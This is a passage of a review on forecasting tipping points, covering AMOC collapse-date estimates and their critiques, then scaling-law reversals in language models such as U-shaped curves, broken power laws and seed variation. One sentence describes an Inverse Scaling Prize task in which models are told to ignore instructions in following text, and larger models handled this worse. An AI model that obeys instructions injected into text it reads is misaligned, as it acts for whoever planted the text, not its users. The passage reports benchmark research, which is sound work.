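Climate scientists have taken the indicators further than ecologists by using them to estimate the year in which an ocean current might collapse. Lenton (2011) notes that an early warning can range from knowing that an event could occur to forecasting when it will. Showing that a threshold lies ahead is harder than showing that a system is becoming less stable, because recovery also slows before some smooth changes. Naming the year is harder still, because the forecaster must also know how far away the threshold is and how quickly conditions will move towards it. A developer who predicts that a trend will break at the next model size is making this last kind of forecast, with size in place of time.

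### Slowing down before eight ancient shifts

Researchers infer ancient temperatures from sediments and ice whose composition depended on the climate. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, analysed eight such records, each ending in an abrupt shift. The oldest shift came about 34 million years ago, when ice caps formed on a tropical Earth. Four others ended ice ages, and one turned North Africa from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago.

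They applied the standard procedure to the part of each record before its shift. Lag-1 autocorrelation rose in all eight cases, with Kendall's tau between 0.17 and 0.83. The three most detailed records, each with more than 450 points, had tau values of 0.69 or higher. The desert record had only about 30 points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart.

When the team repeated the analysis on randomised data, they found that about half of the eight trends could easily have arisen by chance. They then combined the eight p-values by Fisher's method, which tests whether the p-values as a group are lower than chance would produce, and got 0.003. This is good evidence that at least some of the systems slowed down, but it doesn't show how many. Three p-values of 0.01 and five of 0.5, for example, would give a combined value of about 0.005. The records also contain no comparison periods without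 a shift, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Marten Scheffer, one of the researchers, said in *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008) that slowing shows that a system is heading for a critical point, but that in practice it is hard to say how close the point is. Others soon tried to date the ancient shifts from the data that preceded them. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) reports an excellent prediction for the shift 34 million years ago, but that record has the strongest trend of the eight, and those making the prediction already knew when the shift had happened.

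The North African record may have been too coarse to show some warning signs. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* (2024) used a sediment core from southern Ethiopia and found that the climate there began to flicker more than a thousand years before it dried out, with extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years. A record with one point per century could not have shown these events. The study also found that the tipping was hard to date, even in hindsight, and without a date nobody can calculate exactly how early the warning signs began.

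### Rapid warmings without a warning

During the last ice age, the climate repeatedly jumped from a cold state to a warmer one. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, studied these jumps, called Dansgaard–Oeschger events, in a high-resolution Greenland ice core. They computed variance and autocorrelation in the years before each jump and found that the two did not rise significantly together before any of them. The waiting times between jumps also fit a process in which a jump is equally likely every year. They concluded that noise had caused the jumps and that early detection of future ones "might be wishful thinking".

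Ditlevsen and Johnsen also criticised the earlier study for relying on autocorrelation alone. In the standard theory, slower recovery raises the variance too, unless the disturbances weaken by just enough to cancel the effect, which the pair regard as an unlikely coincidence. Their objection is strong for a system with one variable near a fold, but weaker for more complicated systems, such as the chaotic prey population whose variance fell as its autocorrelation rose.

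Their negative result is fairly convincing, because selecting records that end in a chance jump tends to produce false warnings, and they still found none. But in their simulation of an approaching fold, the change in autocorrelation was hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation, so they could have missed a weak signal. The two studies also looked mostly at different events. Some ancient shifts may have followed a loss of stability while others were caused by noise. If so, a shift could still be coming when the indicators are steady.

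### Measuring the Atlantic overturning circulation

Model studies and climate reconstructions link the ice-age jumps to the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). According to *Atlantic overturning*, warm, salty water flows north in the upper ocean and colder water returns south at depth, which carries a lot of heat north across the equator. Simple theory implies that the circulation could flip between "on" and "off", but it is unclear whether the real AMOC can.

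Scientists have measured the strength of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability* (2025) cites an estimate that detecting a decline takes 29 to 67 years of such data. Early-warning indicators need even longer records. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) got up to 250 years' warning of a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

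Researchers therefore use a proxy, a quantity with a longer record that should vary with the circulation. The most common is the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that receives heat from the circulation. If the circulation weakens, this region should warm less than it otherwise would. Researchers subtract the global average sea surface temperature to remove the general warming, and use the remainder as an index of the circulation's strength. These records go back to about 1870.

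Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, found significant warning signs in eight indices based on temperature and salinity. Besides measuring variance and autocorrelation, Boers estimated the recovery rate directly from how strongly each deviation predicted the next change. This estimate allowed for disturbances becoming more persistent over time, which can raise a system's autocorrelation even if its stability hasn't changed. Boers concluded that over the past century the circulation may have moved from relatively stable conditions to a point close to a critical transition, but did not give a date for the transition.

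### From slower recovery to a date

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) reported early-warning signs in a subpolar temperature index, where both variance and autocorrelation had been above their normal range since about 1970. Peter Ditlevsen had earlier co-written a paper sceptical of such warnings for the abrupt climate shifts of the last ice age.

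The method assumes that the index follows the fold equation, with a constant A to fit the scale of the data:

dx/dt = m − A·x²

The model also includes random disturbances. Its control parameter m stays constant until some year, then falls linearly to zero at the tipping point. The recovery rate is 2√(A·m), so its square also falls linearly. If researchers can measure the recovery rate in several periods, they can plot its square against time and extend the line to zero to estimate when the tipping point will occur.

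In the sliding-window version of the method, the best fit has m starting to fall in 1924, when the recovery rate was about 3.1 per year, and declining in a straight line to zero in 2057. The fit implies a recovery rate of about 2.1 per year in 1995, near the middle of the last window. If that 1995 rate were 10% too low or too high, a line for m drawn through the 1924 and 1995 points alone would put the collapse at about 2087 or 2038, respectively.

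The second version fits the equation to the whole record at once, which uses the data more efficiently if the equation is right. It gives a tipping date of 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. The original interval was 2025 to 2095, but an *Author Correction* (2025) fixed a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years. Random disturbances could tip the circulation before the calculated date.

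The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf said it was still very uncertain where the tipping point was, but that the study added to evidence that it was much closer than people had thought. He gave weight to the fact that several approaches gave similar results, but many of them use the same few temperature records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Why the estimated dates span centuries

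*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on simulated data. One of its models had no threshold, only a drifting average and disturbances that changed over time. In 1,000 runs of this model, the method nearly always predicted a collapse before 2200, and in 19% of runs it predicted one before 2023. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used a plot to show that their equation fitted the real data, and the same kind of plot looked about as good for these simulations.

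*Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse* (Morr, Boers and colleagues, 2026) replaced the quadratic equation with a cubic one. The quadratic always has a tipping point, because m must eventually reach zero if it keeps falling. A cubic can have a tipping point or change smoothly, so fitting it to data can give either result. The cubic fitted the real index better, by 10 points on the Akaike information criterion, and the best fit was a smooth, continuing decline with no collapse.

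About 75% of the records simulated from this smooth model passed the original test for rising variance and autocorrelation. The original method typically predicted a collapse in the middle of this century, although the model has none. The same signs of slowing can therefore appear whether a threshold is a few decades away or does not exist.

The table shows how the date changes with other choices. All the rows except the last assume that there is a tipping point.

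| Analysis of the temperature index | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, global average subtracted twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Same method, global average subtracted once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Same method, global average subtracted three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty on small A, original code | – | 2042–2834 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty on small A, revised code | – | 2042–5108 |
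| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version with a weaker assumption about A | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Morr and colleagues, cubic equation | No collapse | – |

The penalty on small values of A has a large effect because the data barely constrain A, so the interval obtained with the penalty is narrow partly because of what the researchers assumed. Morr and colleagues checked this by simulating records with known tipping dates. When the true date was 2174, about 15% of the simulated records gave an interval at least as early as the published one, which ends in 2109. A method with 95% coverage should miss the true date in no more than 5% of cases.

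The choice of index is also disputed. Most earlier work subtracted the global average from the subpolar temperature once. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted it twice because the subpolar region should warm faster than the world average and a factor of 1.95 best matched a few direct measurements of the circulation. Morr and colleagues found that the Pacific at similar latitudes had warmed only 1.02 times as fast as the global sea surface. When they repeated the match to the direct measurements, the best factor was 0.29 or 0.92, depending on how they aligned the data. Using a different index, the temperature difference between the North and South Atlantic, moved the predicted date by centuries or millennia, and to infinity in some of the tests by Ben-Yami and colleagues.

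It is also doubtful that the index measures how the circulation recovers from disturbances. The fitted rate of 3.1 per year means a disturbance shrinks by almost two-thirds in about four months. In climate models, however, the circulation varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. The fast fluctuations that determine the estimated date may reflect the sea surface more than the current beneath it.

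Finally, the forecast assumes that the pressure on the circulation will keep growing linearly. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen note that the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration has risen almost linearly. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that this trend would continue only in an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use, and that ice melt responds nonlinearly to warming. A developer has an advantage here, because the control parameter in a sweep is model size and the developer chooses its next value. But the developer would still have to know which equation to extend, and the quadratic and the cubic fitted the existing data about equally well.

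### Whether a threshold exists

Researchers can use climate models to answer some questions that the historical record can't. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, made the Atlantic circulation collapse in a complex climate model by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026) notes that such collapses now occur in models of every level of complexity, but that the circulation doesn't collapse abruptly this century in any of the latest generation of models assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The collapse experiments often use idealised amounts of fresh water, so they show that a threshold can exist but not that warming will reach it.

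Two studies from the second half of 2026 complicate the idea of a single threshold. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) warmed a climate model by up to 10 °C. The Atlantic circulation became weak enough to meet a common definition of collapse. However, it weakened almost in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly when the model cooled. An observer who defined collapse only by the strength of the current would have wrongly recorded a tipping point.

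van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that the outcome depends on speed. When carbon dioxide rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation stayed stable up to 5.5 °C of warming. When it rose faster, the circulation collapsed at 2 °C. This is the kind of tipping in which the stable state moves faster than the system can follow, and no fixed temperature marks the threshold.

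*Predicting tipping points* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether simulated collapses are true shifts between two stable states or temporary responses. Researchers also disagree about the present trend. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) appeared only 18 months after *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025). The conclusions in their titles are not strictly contradictory, since a current can lose stability before it loses much strength.

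Some researchers have turned from general statistics to physical precursors. In their simulated collapse, van Westen and colleagues found that the results of the classical indicators depended on which stretch of data they analysed. They proposed watching how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, because this transport reached a minimum before the collapse. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. These signs resemble Howe's precursor alarm for copying, which also came from knowledge of the mechanism. But Howe could test the alarm on many runs, including some in which copying never formed. A simulation with a single collapse can't show how often the Gulf Stream jumps without a collapse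 following.

### When better measurements look like a warning

The number of sea-temperature readings has grown roughly exponentially over the past 150 years, and this alone can change the indicators. Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators*, examined how. The direction of the error depends on how the compilers of each dataset dealt with missing readings:

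- If they average whatever readings exist, random errors cancel better as the number of readings grows. The variance falls over time and can hide a real loss of stability.
- If they fill gaps by pulling uncertain values towards the long-term average, the early record looks too calm. Halving every deviation cuts the variance to a quarter, so the variance rises as real readings replace the estimates. The dataset behind the 2065 estimate has this problem, according to Morr and colleagues.
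- If they fill a gap from the previous month's value, the early record gets an artificial autocorrelation. In the salinity data, this was about 0.9 from month to month, whatever the ocean was doing.

The salinity data seemed to show a significant rise in variance across the whole Atlantic. Ben-Yami and colleagues then simulated records with no loss of stability, gave them the same gaps as the real data, and filled those gaps in a similar way. The rise was no longer significant anywhere when compared with these simulated records.

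The slower recovery that Boers had found held up better. The team generated thousands of versions of the subpolar temperature index, each consistent with the known measurement errors. The trend towards slower recovery was significant in 86% of the versions based on data with gaps and in 65% of those based on data with the gaps filled. On maps, the significant areas shrank to parts of the North Atlantic near the main path of the circulation, where a real signal should be. This supports the claim that something in the North Atlantic, possibly the subpolar gyre, is losing stability. Some researchers think the gyre has its own tipping point.

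A developer can create the same kind of false signal by improving a test partway through a project. Suppose a model's true score varies around 50% across checkpoints, with a standard deviation of two points and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8. The developer tests each early checkpoint on a fresh random sample of 100 questions, and each later one on 1,000. Random sampling of questions adds a variance of 25 to the early scores but only 2.5 to the later ones. The measured autocorrelation therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.49, while the measured variance falls from 29 to 6.5, even though the true score fluctuates as before.

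Requiring both indicators to rise would prevent this false alarm, but not one caused by filling gaps in the data, which can raise both at once. It is safer to measure every model and checkpoint the same way. A developer who has kept the old checkpoints can run a new test on all of them, whereas climate scientists can't take more readings of the Atlantic in 1880.

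## What curves fitted to small models can predict

Predictions from a curve fitted to the scores of small models depend on the choice of equation. The forecast collapse of the Atlantic circulation, for example, disappeared when researchers replaced a quadratic equation with a cubic one. A straight line or a simple power law never changes direction, so it can't predict a reversal however well it fits. Equations that can change direction have more constants to estimate, and a sweep usually contains only a handful of models to estimate them from.

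### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Much of the early evidence on reversals comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize. McKenzie and colleagues invited the public to submit tasks on which larger language models do worse. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, but none met their criteria for a higher prize. They tested the tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned about five orders of magnitude in training compute. Some of these models were private, so entrants could not pick examples that exploited the quirks of one model series. Contractors also checked a sample of the answers to each winning task, because mislabelled answers would produce inverse scaling too.

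In the Resisting Correction task, a model must repeat a sentence without fixing its mistake. It chooses between a misspelt word, such as "prios", and the correct one, "priors". Small models usually repeat the mistake, while larger ones correct it more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on patterns learned in training, even when the prompt conflicts with them.

Another winning task, NeQA, consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted after "is". The proposed cause is a distractor task, an easier problem that a model can mistake for the real one. Here the distractor is the original question. A small model guesses, but a somewhat larger one may overlook the "not" and choose the answer to the original question, which is now wrong.

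The organisers proposed two other causes, which were imitation of bad reasoning in the training text and prompt examples that are correct but misleading. Hindsight Neglect illustrates the second. In its prompt examples, the good bets all won and the bad bets all lost, so a model can answer correctly by looking only at the outcome. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models generally start near chance on this task and drop below it at around 10²² operations of training compute. A sweep that stopped at a tenth of that compute would have shown little except scores near chance.

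In a task called Prompt Injection, the prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows. Models got better at this with scale at first, then got worse.

### From falling scores to U-shaped curves

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. With that model included, four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six had become U-shaped, including Resisting Correction and NeQA, and one improved steadily. The organisers had chosen the tasks because scores fell in the models then available, so some recovery in a larger model is unsurprising. Still, extending the falling curves would have predicted the wrong direction for most of the tasks.

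The largest model can still do poorly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On Resisting Correction, the 540-billion-parameter model scored close to or below the smallest one, and on NeQA even the best model was near chance.

Wei and colleagues offer a speculative explanation in which small models can do neither the real task nor a distractor task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models learn to ignore it. A simplified version of NeQA with two options per question shows how this could work. Suppose a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to the original question. When it does know the answer, it gets the negated question right if it notices the "not" and wrong if it doesn't. The figures below are invented.

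| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the original answer | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Notices the "not" | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Score | 42% | 32% | 42% | 68% |

Both abilities improve throughout, but the score falls and then rises. A line through the first two scores predicts 22% for the third model. A developer who measured the two abilities separately could extend both curves and predict the recovery. The developer would need to know what the distractor is, and Wei and colleagues warn that the two tasks may affect each other in ways that separate measurements would not show.

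Results depend on the wording of the test as well as the size of the model. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, the four remaining cases of inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed the reasoning step by step, models of every size answered nearly all the questions on one logic task correctly.

### Reversals in newer models

The models in those studies are several generations old, and the contest rewarded people for finding unusual tasks. Newer studies have looked for reversals in standard benchmarks.

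*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which small models beat large ones. It also tested whether the large models failed because their answers were too long. Three small and four large models answered these 115 problems again under a word limit, usually 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading. The small models' lead shrank from 44.2 percentage points to 14.8, almost entirely because the large models improved.

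With the limit, the ranking reversed on two of the five benchmarks. The large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead in school mathematics, and from 27.3 points behind to 15.9 points ahead on science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the small models' lead grew slightly.

The two reversals rest on only 13 and 11 problems. Some of the narrowing could also be regression to the mean. The large models had already failed on these problems, so any change of wording might have improved their results. A neutral rewording of the prompt, with no limit on length, would have tested this.

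If the explanation is right, some reversals in a sweep come from how the developer prompts the model, and running the sweep with several prompts would expose them. Lourie and colleagues point out more broadly that realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental set-up can each alter how performance on downstream tasks depends on scale.

*On the Limits of Scale* compares pairs of image-and-text models from the same family on the same questions, counting how many only the smaller model got right and how many only the larger one did. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. On a set of 150 jigsaw puzzles, for example, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL solved 44 that the 32-billion-parameter version missed, while the larger version solved 11 that the smaller one missed. If the two models were equally good, a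 split at least that favourable to the smaller one would occur about four times in a million.

Most of the 375 cases are much weaker. Only 133 have a p-value below 0.05 before any correction for the number of tests. If the two models in every pair were equally good, chance could produce up to about 520 such results in 10,434 comparisons. The study also found that 87% of the affected curves go both up and down as models get larger. But a curve through several noisy scores, some based on as few as 20 questions, will often do that even if the underlying trend is steady.

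### A formula for curves that break

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this diversity of scaling behaviour as a major obstacle to extrapolation. Developers can try to avoid it by plotting scores against the model's loss instead of its size. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size. A developer can therefore put models of different sizes on one curve, but the next model will have a lower loss than any of them, so the developer still has to extrapolate.

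Another way is to use a formula flexible enough to describe all these shapes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws together smoothly. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where

- y is the measured quantity, such as an error rate, and x is the measure of scale;
- a is the level that y approaches as scale grows without limit, if the curve keeps falling;
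- b sets the height of the curve;
- c₀ is how steeply y − a falls at first, measured as a slope on a plot with logarithmic axes;
- d is the scale at which the break occurs;
- c₁ is the change in slope at the break;
- f is how gradual the break is, with smaller values giving a sharper one.

When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law. When x is much larger than d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f). Raising that to the power −c₁·f gives (x/d)^(−c₁), so the slope changes from c₀ to c₀ + c₁. If the new slope is negative, the error starts to rise and the trend reverses. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket with its own c, d and f.

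A curve with one break has six constants and a curve with two has nine, so the eight models in Microsoft's scaling ladder are too few to determine a curve with two breaks, even if their scores contained no noise. Caballero and colleagues set aside the largest of the models available for fitting and choose the number of breaks that best predicts their scores. This procedure can't detect a break at a larger scale than any of those models.

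The formula gave the best extrapolation on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the best of four simpler formulas. However, the points used for fitting normally included the region around a break. The tests therefore show that the formula can follow a curve once a break has begun to appear, which is easier than predicting the break in advance.

Caballero and colleagues also found more variation between seeds when they varied model size than when they varied the amount of training data. On some tasks, scores from seven sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 were enough to predict the score of the eighth, but many other tasks would need considerably more sizes.

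### How close to the break the models must be

Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of the method on a very small network that learned to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 runs at most or all of the sizes they plotted. Averaging successful and failed runs together can hide what happens in either group. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 examples. They needed some points with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times as many as where the improvement sped up, to predict the rest of the curve accurately.

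They then replaced the real results with points calculated from the fitted formula, which removed the noise. They still needed points up to at least 415, almost at the break. More replicates would therefore have reduced how far past the break they had to go, but could not have given them a useful lead time.

The formula shows why. Suppose a is zero and the error falls in proportion to 1/√x before the break and rises in proportion to √x after it, so that c₀ = 0.5 and c₁ = −1. The table shows how far the error is already above its earlier trend at three scales below the break.

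| Sharpness of the break | At a tenth of the break scale | At half | At nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (f = 1) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Intermediate (f = 0.25) | Less than 0.01% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Sharp (f = 0.1) | Practically zero | 0.01% | 3% |

If each model in a sweep is twice as large as the one before, the largest model below the break could be only half the break size. For a sharp break, that model's error would be 0.01% above the trend, a difference too small for any ordinary benchmark to measure.

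Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the formula to several quantities that vary at once, such as model size, training data and training steps. They tested it on sparse parity, a task in which a network receives 40 bits and has to determine whether the number of ones in four fixed but unknown positions is odd or even. The loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred steps, but their formula accurately predicted results outside the fitted range. Each point in the main test was the average of more than 100 runs.

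They too repeated the exercise with noise-free simulated points, and found that the fitted points must lie sufficiently close to every break. They do not give a general figure for how close. The condition is much the same as for four-digit addition, but it may be easier to meet with several variables, because the position of some breaks in the new formula depends on a combination of quantities. For example, if a break occurs where model size multiplied by training steps reaches a certain value, a model one-tenth the size reaches it after ten times as many steps. A developer could then collect points near the break without training a large model.

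Other breaks in the formula depend on a single quantity. If that quantity is model size, training small models for longer would not reveal the break. The decline of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on Resisting Correction may be such a break, since none of the seven smaller models declined in the same way during training.

In the 2026 paper, every curve that changed direction seemed to be the sum of a falling power law and a rising one. The gradual break in the table is such a sum, because with the break at x = 1, (1/√x)(1 + x) = 1/√x + √x. In these sums, f equals 1 divided by the size of the change in slope, so the sharp break in the table would require a change of 10 instead of 1. Reversals of this form would therefore usually be gradual and leave traces well below the break, which is encouraging for anyone trying to predict them. But the examples that Caballero and colleagues give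 are overfitting and badly chosen training settings, such as too high a learning rate. Whether reversals in tasks like Prompt Injection have the same form is unknown.

### Uncertainty about breaks not yet seen

A fitted curve gives a single forecast, which may look more certain than it is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network on artificial scaling curves to return a range of likely outcomes. They point out that when a curve is flat, the error may have reached its limit or may be about to drop. They also criticise the broken power law because, if the error is rising at the end of the fitted data, it extends the rise indefinitely. In their experience, the error nearly always starts to fall again eventually.

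Their own method covers that second case, but they deliberately did not train the network to predict a change of direction from a part of the curve where the error was still falling smoothly. They considered such breaks too hard to predict, because almost anything could happen next and the forecasts would become too vague to use. This is a reasonable choice for planning ordinary training runs, but a narrow forecast range from this method does not indicate that a reversal is unlikely, because the method assumes that a falling error will keep falling.

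### Trends hidden in a flat average

Average accuracy on a task sometimes hides changes that are already visible in groups of its questions. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 language models from 19 families on six multiple-choice tasks where accuracy stays flat over a wide range of compute and then rises suddenly. They sorted each task's questions by difficulty.

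Performance on the hard questions fell with scale and then recovered, while performance on the easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, and the sudden improvement began at about the scale where performance on the easy questions started to rise again. Wu and Lo attribute the U-shape on hard questions to distractors. On one hard question, about what heat *doesn't* do according to the second law of thermodynamics, models below the threshold gave the correct option the lowest average probability of the four.

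Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has five steps:

1. Choose the threshold and keep only the models below it.
2. Score each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56.
3. Sort the questions by their average score over these models and divide them into easy, medium and hard groups.
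4. Fit one polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the easy group and another to the hard group, extend both past the threshold and average them.
5. Convert the result to accuracy, using the relation between score and accuracy in the models below the threshold.

The choice of score in the second step matters because accuracy on the hardest questions stayed near zero while the probability of the correct answer fell and then recovered.

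Wu and Lo tested the method on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. They compared it with an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy, but judged the results from plots and did not report numerical measures of error. On MMLU, only their method predicted the coming rise. On arithmetic, both forecasts were reasonable, but only theirs showed the improvement speeding up. The separate fits for easy and hard questions were less accurate than the combined one. On MMLU, the easy curve was too high and the hard curve too low, so the errors partly cancelled in the average.

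The method failed under several changes:

- Higher-degree polynomials, such as a seventh-degree curve for the easy questions or a fourth-degree curve for the hard ones, gave poor forecasts.
- On MMLU, the forecast with a fifth-degree curve broke down when the cutoff moved to 37% less compute.
- On a task that requires an exact string of letters, Wu and Lo could not find a score that both separated easy questions from hard ones and tracked accuracy.

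They also chose each threshold by looking at where accuracy rose. A developer making a real forecast would not know the threshold, and the MMLU result suggests that stopping somewhat short of it can ruin the prediction.

### What splitting the questions adds

In the invented example below, each model has ten times as many parameters as the one before. The last column continues the quadratic curve that passes exactly through the first four scores.

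| Questions | 10M | 100M | 1B | 10B | Forecast for 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 24 | 17 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Easy | 26 | 33 | 36 | 35 | 30 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The split shows that the models are changing, which the average completely hides. But splitting doesn't improve the forecast. If a developer fits a polynomial of the same degree to each group by least squares and averages the two, the result is always the same as fitting a polynomial of that degree to the average.

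Slice-and-Sandwich gives a different answer only because Wu and Lo fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy questions and a quadratic to the hard ones. They chose these degrees partly because they had seen scores on both groups improve past the threshold. The average in the table will rise sharply only if scores on the easy questions stop falling, and the four scores don't indicate when that will happen. The forecast therefore still depends on predicting a break that the small models have not reached.

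Sorting the questions into easy and hard groups could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose a medium-sized model makes confident guesses that have nothing to do with the right answer. Questions it happens to get right will tend to end up in the easy group, and those it gets wrong in the hard group, so its scores will peak in the easy group and dip in the hard one. Some of Wu and Lo's examples look like this. On an easy question about cacao seeds, three Pythia models of increasing size gave the correct answer probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. On a hard question about reflected light, the probabilities were 0.11, 0.02 and 0.18. The middle model was the most confident both times, and the largest was closest to an even guess.

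On three other tasks where performance improved steadily, the same sorting produced no such pattern, which is some evidence that the trends are real. However, models guess less on tasks where they improve steadily, so chance has less effect on how the questions are sorted. A better check would be to sort the questions with one set of models and measure the trends with another.

These three tasks also leave the false-alarm rate unknown. A developer would want to use the method to find out whether a breakthrough is coming on a task where every small model scores about the same. All six flat tasks that Wu and Lo examined eventually improved, so nobody knows how often a task that stays flat as models grow would also show opposite trends in its easy and hard questions.

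## What many training runs at each size reveal

Averaging can hide opposite trends in a benchmark's easy and hard questions, and it can hide a similar divide between training runs of the same size. Most sweeps can't show the divide between runs because they contain only one run per size. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size. On some tasks, the runs split into successes and failures, with few in between.

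### Counting and addition with hundreds of seeds

The researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must list every number from the first to the second. The lists had lengths of up to 30 in training and 60 in the main test. In the addition task, training used lengths of up to 35 and the main test used a length of 40. Both tests therefore measure whether a model has learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it saw in training.

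Zhao and colleagues varied depth (the number of layers) and width (the size of each layer) separately. They widened the layers by adding attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a network draws on at each position. At each size, they trained 250 replicates on counting or 200 on addition.

At many sizes, the histogram of test accuracy had one peak near the bottom and another near the top. A developer who trains one model per size sees only one result from each histogram, so the resulting curve depends heavily on luck. To show how much, Zhao and colleagues scored each seed's curve on breakthroughness and linearity. Both scores divide the curve's overall rise by a typical step between neighbouring sizes, but breakthroughness uses the root of the median squared step and linearity uses the root of the mean squared step. If accuracy rises by 0.215 at each of four steps,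 both scores are 4. If it rises by 0.80 at one step and by 0.02 at the other three, the overall rise is still 0.86, but breakthroughness is 43 and linearity is only 2.1.

On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve across model sizes and seed 205 the straightest, with the same data and settings. The seed numbers themselves have no significance. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

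Training only one model at each size can produce an apparent reversal even when the success rate rises steadily with size. Suppose 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing sizes. If a developer trains one model at each size, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will fail even though a smaller one succeeded.

Ordinary noise can also create false trends, even when the results don't form two clusters. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error rate of a fine-tuned model fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as its training set grew, which looked like steady improvement. The team then ran three new seeds at each of the four training-set sizes, and the average error of these runs was about 0.04 at every size.

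### The split appears before the typical breakthrough

The smallest addition models all failed. Some runs first succeeded when the networks had two attention heads per layer or, in the depth experiments, three layers. Failures were still more common at those sizes, so the most common accuracy stayed low. It jumped only at a larger size, when successes began to outnumber failures. A developer who trained one model per size would probably have placed the breakthrough at that larger size.

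Between these two points, the change was gradual. Zhao and colleagues counted an addition run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose fairly smoothly, even at the size where the typical run seemed to improve suddenly. The 2026 conference version, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, puts the start of the split "well before most seeds achieve breakthrough".

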